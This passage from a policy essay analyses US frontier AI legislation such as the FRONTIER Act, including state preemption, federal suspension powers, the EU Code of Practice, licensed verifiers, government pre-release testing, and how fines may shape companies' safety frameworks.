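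The FRONTIER Act keeps one departure that makes the rules stricter, which is that developers would have to report the theft of a model's weights even if nobody was hurt. It also has a leftover of a kind often found in copied and revised texts. Its definitions are numbered, but other clauses refer to them by letter, so readers have to work out that "subsection (l)" means paragraph 12.

The sponsors and their critics disagreed about how many state laws the June draft would displace. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) listed a California law on disclosing training data and part of another on watermarking AI-generated content. It said the draft would "federalize" the three frontier AI laws. Bullock expected courts to go further and consider what a state law does as well as what it names. The Supreme Court once struck down a California ban on selling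 certain meat because the ban in effect regulated slaughterhouses, which only federal law could do. By the same reasoning, the draft could have displaced a chatbot law if companies could comply only by changing how they train their models. Bullock thought it would almost certainly displace Colorado's SB 189.

The FRONTIER Act limits preemption to three subjects and spares state laws that protect minors. Public Knowledge, an advocacy group that had opposed the June draft, endorsed the new bill, Capitol Releases reports. But the three-year limit is gone, and the narrower wording creates new puzzles:

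- The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) explains that the clause is aimed at the California, New York and Illinois laws. The clause itself blocks only "new" obligations, so those states could argue that their existing duties survive.
- The three subjects don't include bans on dangerous releases. A state could therefore lose its disclosure law and still try to pass the stricter ban that California and New York gave up, unless a court found that it conflicted with federal law.
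- They don't include protection for whistleblowers either, so California's would probably survive. That matters because Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* complains that the bill gives whistleblowers no way to report violations.

The bill would also revive a power that the states dropped, by letting the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model's development, release or internal use after finding an imminent catastrophic risk. A first order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, and any renewal would require a new finding. A company that defied an order could owe $10 million a day.

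In the Senate, John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a "duty of care" that would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported in mid-September that consensus was hard to reach and that President Trump still opposed regulation. After November's elections, Smith's *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (2026) predicted that the results could bring a federal standard but wouldn't end the patchwork of state laws.

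### Pressure without a new law

Trump has tried to discourage state AI laws without waiting for Congress. His December 2025 executive order created a task force to challenge them in court and outlined possible limits on federal funding for states with "onerous" AI laws, according to CSIS. An executive order can't cancel a state law, so the task force has to persuade judges to block it.

The order's funding threat is coercive, like the threat to withhold highway money from states with a low drinking age, but it pushes states toward having fewer laws rather than adopting a particular one. The Justice Department's part in the suit against Colorado's AI act may have hastened the act's repeal, but New York and Illinois still completed their frontier AI laws in 2026.

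### The cases for one rule and for many

Obernolte argues that a national law would give developers "clear rules of the road" (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). Trahan's office adds that state attorneys general could help enforce it, so the public wouldn't depend on the federal government alone. According to Khan's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), OpenAI has proposed what it calls "reverse federalism", in which Congress would turn recent and pending state laws into federal ones. That would suit OpenAI, which already has to follow many of those rules.

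Bullock makes a different argument, that Illinois may lack the capacity to run its audit program. The state requires audits but gives no agency explicit power to write detailed rules for them, and it has little experience running complex programs for technology companies based elsewhere. The federal Commerce Department has far more staff and expertise. This resembles the argument about part-time legislatures, except that the difficulty is in running the program rather than writing the law.

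Opponents of preemption reply that Congress moves more slowly than the technology. Brad Carson, who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, said the June draft would turn today's minimum for state AI laws "into a federal ceiling". Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI argued that a national standard should protect people at least as much as it preempts. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quotes both. Bullock called the draft the best federal framework yet, but thought it would do more harm than good because it would block laws that states might pass between 2027 and 2029.

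Much of this dispute depends on how soon the rules will need to change. The FRONTIER Act would let officials raise the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending, but not lower them. If small, cheap models became dangerous, Congress would have to amend the act to cover them, and states couldn't cover them with their own disclosure or audit rules.

### Europe's code as a template

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to evaluate those models, assess and reduce risks, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity. It leaves the details to a separate Code of Practice, whose safety chapter works much like a template for a company framework. Signing the code is voluntary, but developers must meet the act's requirements whether or not they sign.

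Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral AI signed the whole code in 2025. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

The European rules are broader than the American ones. They apply in full to models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the usual American threshold. CSIS cites Epoch AI estimates from May 2026 that put about 18 models above the European threshold and three above the American one. The code also covers risks to society, such as large-scale manipulation. It sets four deadlines for reporting incidents, ranging from two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for harm to someone's health or property.

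A 2025 study from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative compared several companies' frameworks with the code's safety measures and found a great deal of alignment, according to CSIS. The study concluded that rules for frontier AI were becoming coherent around the world. But because the code was new that year, the alignment is better evidence that its drafters wrote down what companies already promised than that the code changed those promises. The alignment is also weak evidence that the commitments are strong, since SaferAI's low scores show that a framework can cover the right subjects and commit the company to very little.

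CSIS also doubts that Europe exported its rules, noting that the same people worked on both sides of the Atlantic. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, supported California's SB 1047 and then chaired the code's working group on reducing technical risks. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford was vice chair of another working group for the code and coauthored the expert report behind SB 53.

How companies' frameworks treat manipulation is a rough test of the code's influence. Google DeepMind added a threshold for manipulation soon after the code came out. OpenAI also signed the code, but by December 2025 it had not restored persuasion to its framework. OpenAI may meet the European requirement through other documents. If so, the code could be making companies' duties more alike even though their best-known policies still differ.

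Even signatories can comply in different ways. The code requires outside evaluation, but a company can skip it if its model is similar to one already considered safe, or if it can't find qualified experts. One company might hire evaluators for every release while another relies on an exception, and both would be following the code.

### One auditor, several companies

Auditors could make companies' practices more alike without any change to the companies' policies. Suppose an auditor asks two companies for a log of everyone who has opened their model weights. Only the first company has one, so the auditor reports a weakness at the second. A year later both keep logs, although neither company's safety framework mentions them. DiMaggio and Powell would call this professional pressure.

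How much audits make companies' practices uniform depends on what the auditor measures. In Illinois, auditors will mostly check whether each company follows its own framework, so an auditor with two clients may have to apply two standards. The companies also choose and pay their auditors. Bullock predicts a race to the bottom, in which auditors compete to give their clients the least trouble. The practices they spread could then be the ones that make an audit easiest to pass.

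The FRONTIER Act tries to prevent this by licensing the verifiers that check the largest developers. An applicant would have to show its independence from the AI industry and explain which tests and measures it planned to use. A verifier could lose its license if models it had approved turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it had identified the problem and the developer had failed to fix it. The government would set minimum requirements for assessments, but each verifier would propose its own methods, so companies with the same verifier would probably become more alike than companies with different ones.

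Verifiers would also have to judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, and two honest verifiers could easily disagree. The bill would protect them from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe, so their main reason to be strict would be the threat of losing their license.

There may also be too few verifiers at first. Americans for Responsible Innovation argues that no independent private market for verification exists yet, so the government should do the work until one develops. A single government tester would also help uniformity, since companies couldn't choose an easier one.

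### The government's tests before release

The government already does some of this testing. CSIS reports that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, has agreements to evaluate models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI before the public can use them. In June 2026, Trump also ordered a voluntary program for reviewing new models, focused on national security and cybersecurity.

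If testers give every company the same hacking test, the companies have a reason to run it themselves first and fix the problems it is likely to reveal. They could end up with similar safeguards against hacking even if their frameworks differ. OpenAI's framework, for example, has a threshold for cyberattacks, and Anthropic's doesn't. The tests would do less to make safeguards similar in areas the government doesn't examine.

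The program's voluntary status is doubtful. On June 12, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5 model, which in practice forced the company to withdraw it from the public. OpenAI later limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the result as licensing in practice. The government can impose similar restrictions on two companies without a common text, but when it decides case by case, it can also treat similar models differently.

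Outsiders can't easily tell which is happening. In early November, the administration was refusing to release information about the testing framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). The policy itself is therefore secret, whereas a school board's policy can be public even when its conduct is hidden.

### Do fines reward smaller promises?

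California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for breaking its own framework. Suppose a company makes ten promises and has a 5% chance of breaking each one in a given year. If the state catches every violation and imposes the maximum, the expected cost is:

10 × 0.05 × $1 million = $500,000 a year

If the company cuts the list to four promises, the cost falls to $200,000. The saving is tiny for a business with more than $500 million in revenue, but lawyers may worry more about publicity than about the fine.

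The FRONTIER Act would make the incentive much stronger, because each day of a violation would count separately. If each broken promise took 100 days to fix, the same ten promises would cost an expected $50 million a year and the four would cost $20 million. The act would also set minimum requirements for frameworks, but a company could still cut its promises down to that minimum. Frameworks would then become more alike, partly because the most ambitious companies had promised less.

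A duty of care like the one in the Senate draft would avoid much of this problem, since it would apply whatever a company had promised. But the duty is vague, so courts would have to decide how much care is enough. Edelman's work on discrimination law suggests that they might accept a well-organized framework as proof of sufficient care.

The revisions made since California's law took effect in January 2026 don't settle whether the fines are leading companies to promise less. Anthropic did weaken its promise to pause, but it blamed competition, and the fine may never have applied to that promise because Anthropic keeps its legal commitments in a separate document. The same revision also added new promises, which the fines wouldn't explain.

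xAI is a better example of how little the law demands. Bullock describes its framework as "barebones" and written in general terms, yet sufficient to comply. But xAI had dropped its specific thresholds before California's governor signed the law, so fear of fines is unlikely to be the main explanation.

Companies' use of separate documents for legal and voluntary commitments may be the most telling sign that fines discourage strong promises. A company that separates them can make ambitious promises in the voluntary document, where no attorney general can enforce them. Researchers could check which promises appear only in each company's voluntary document. The case that fines discourage strong promises would be much stronger if those are mostly the expensive ones, and if companies move more of them out of the enforceable document as the Illinois audits approach in 2028.
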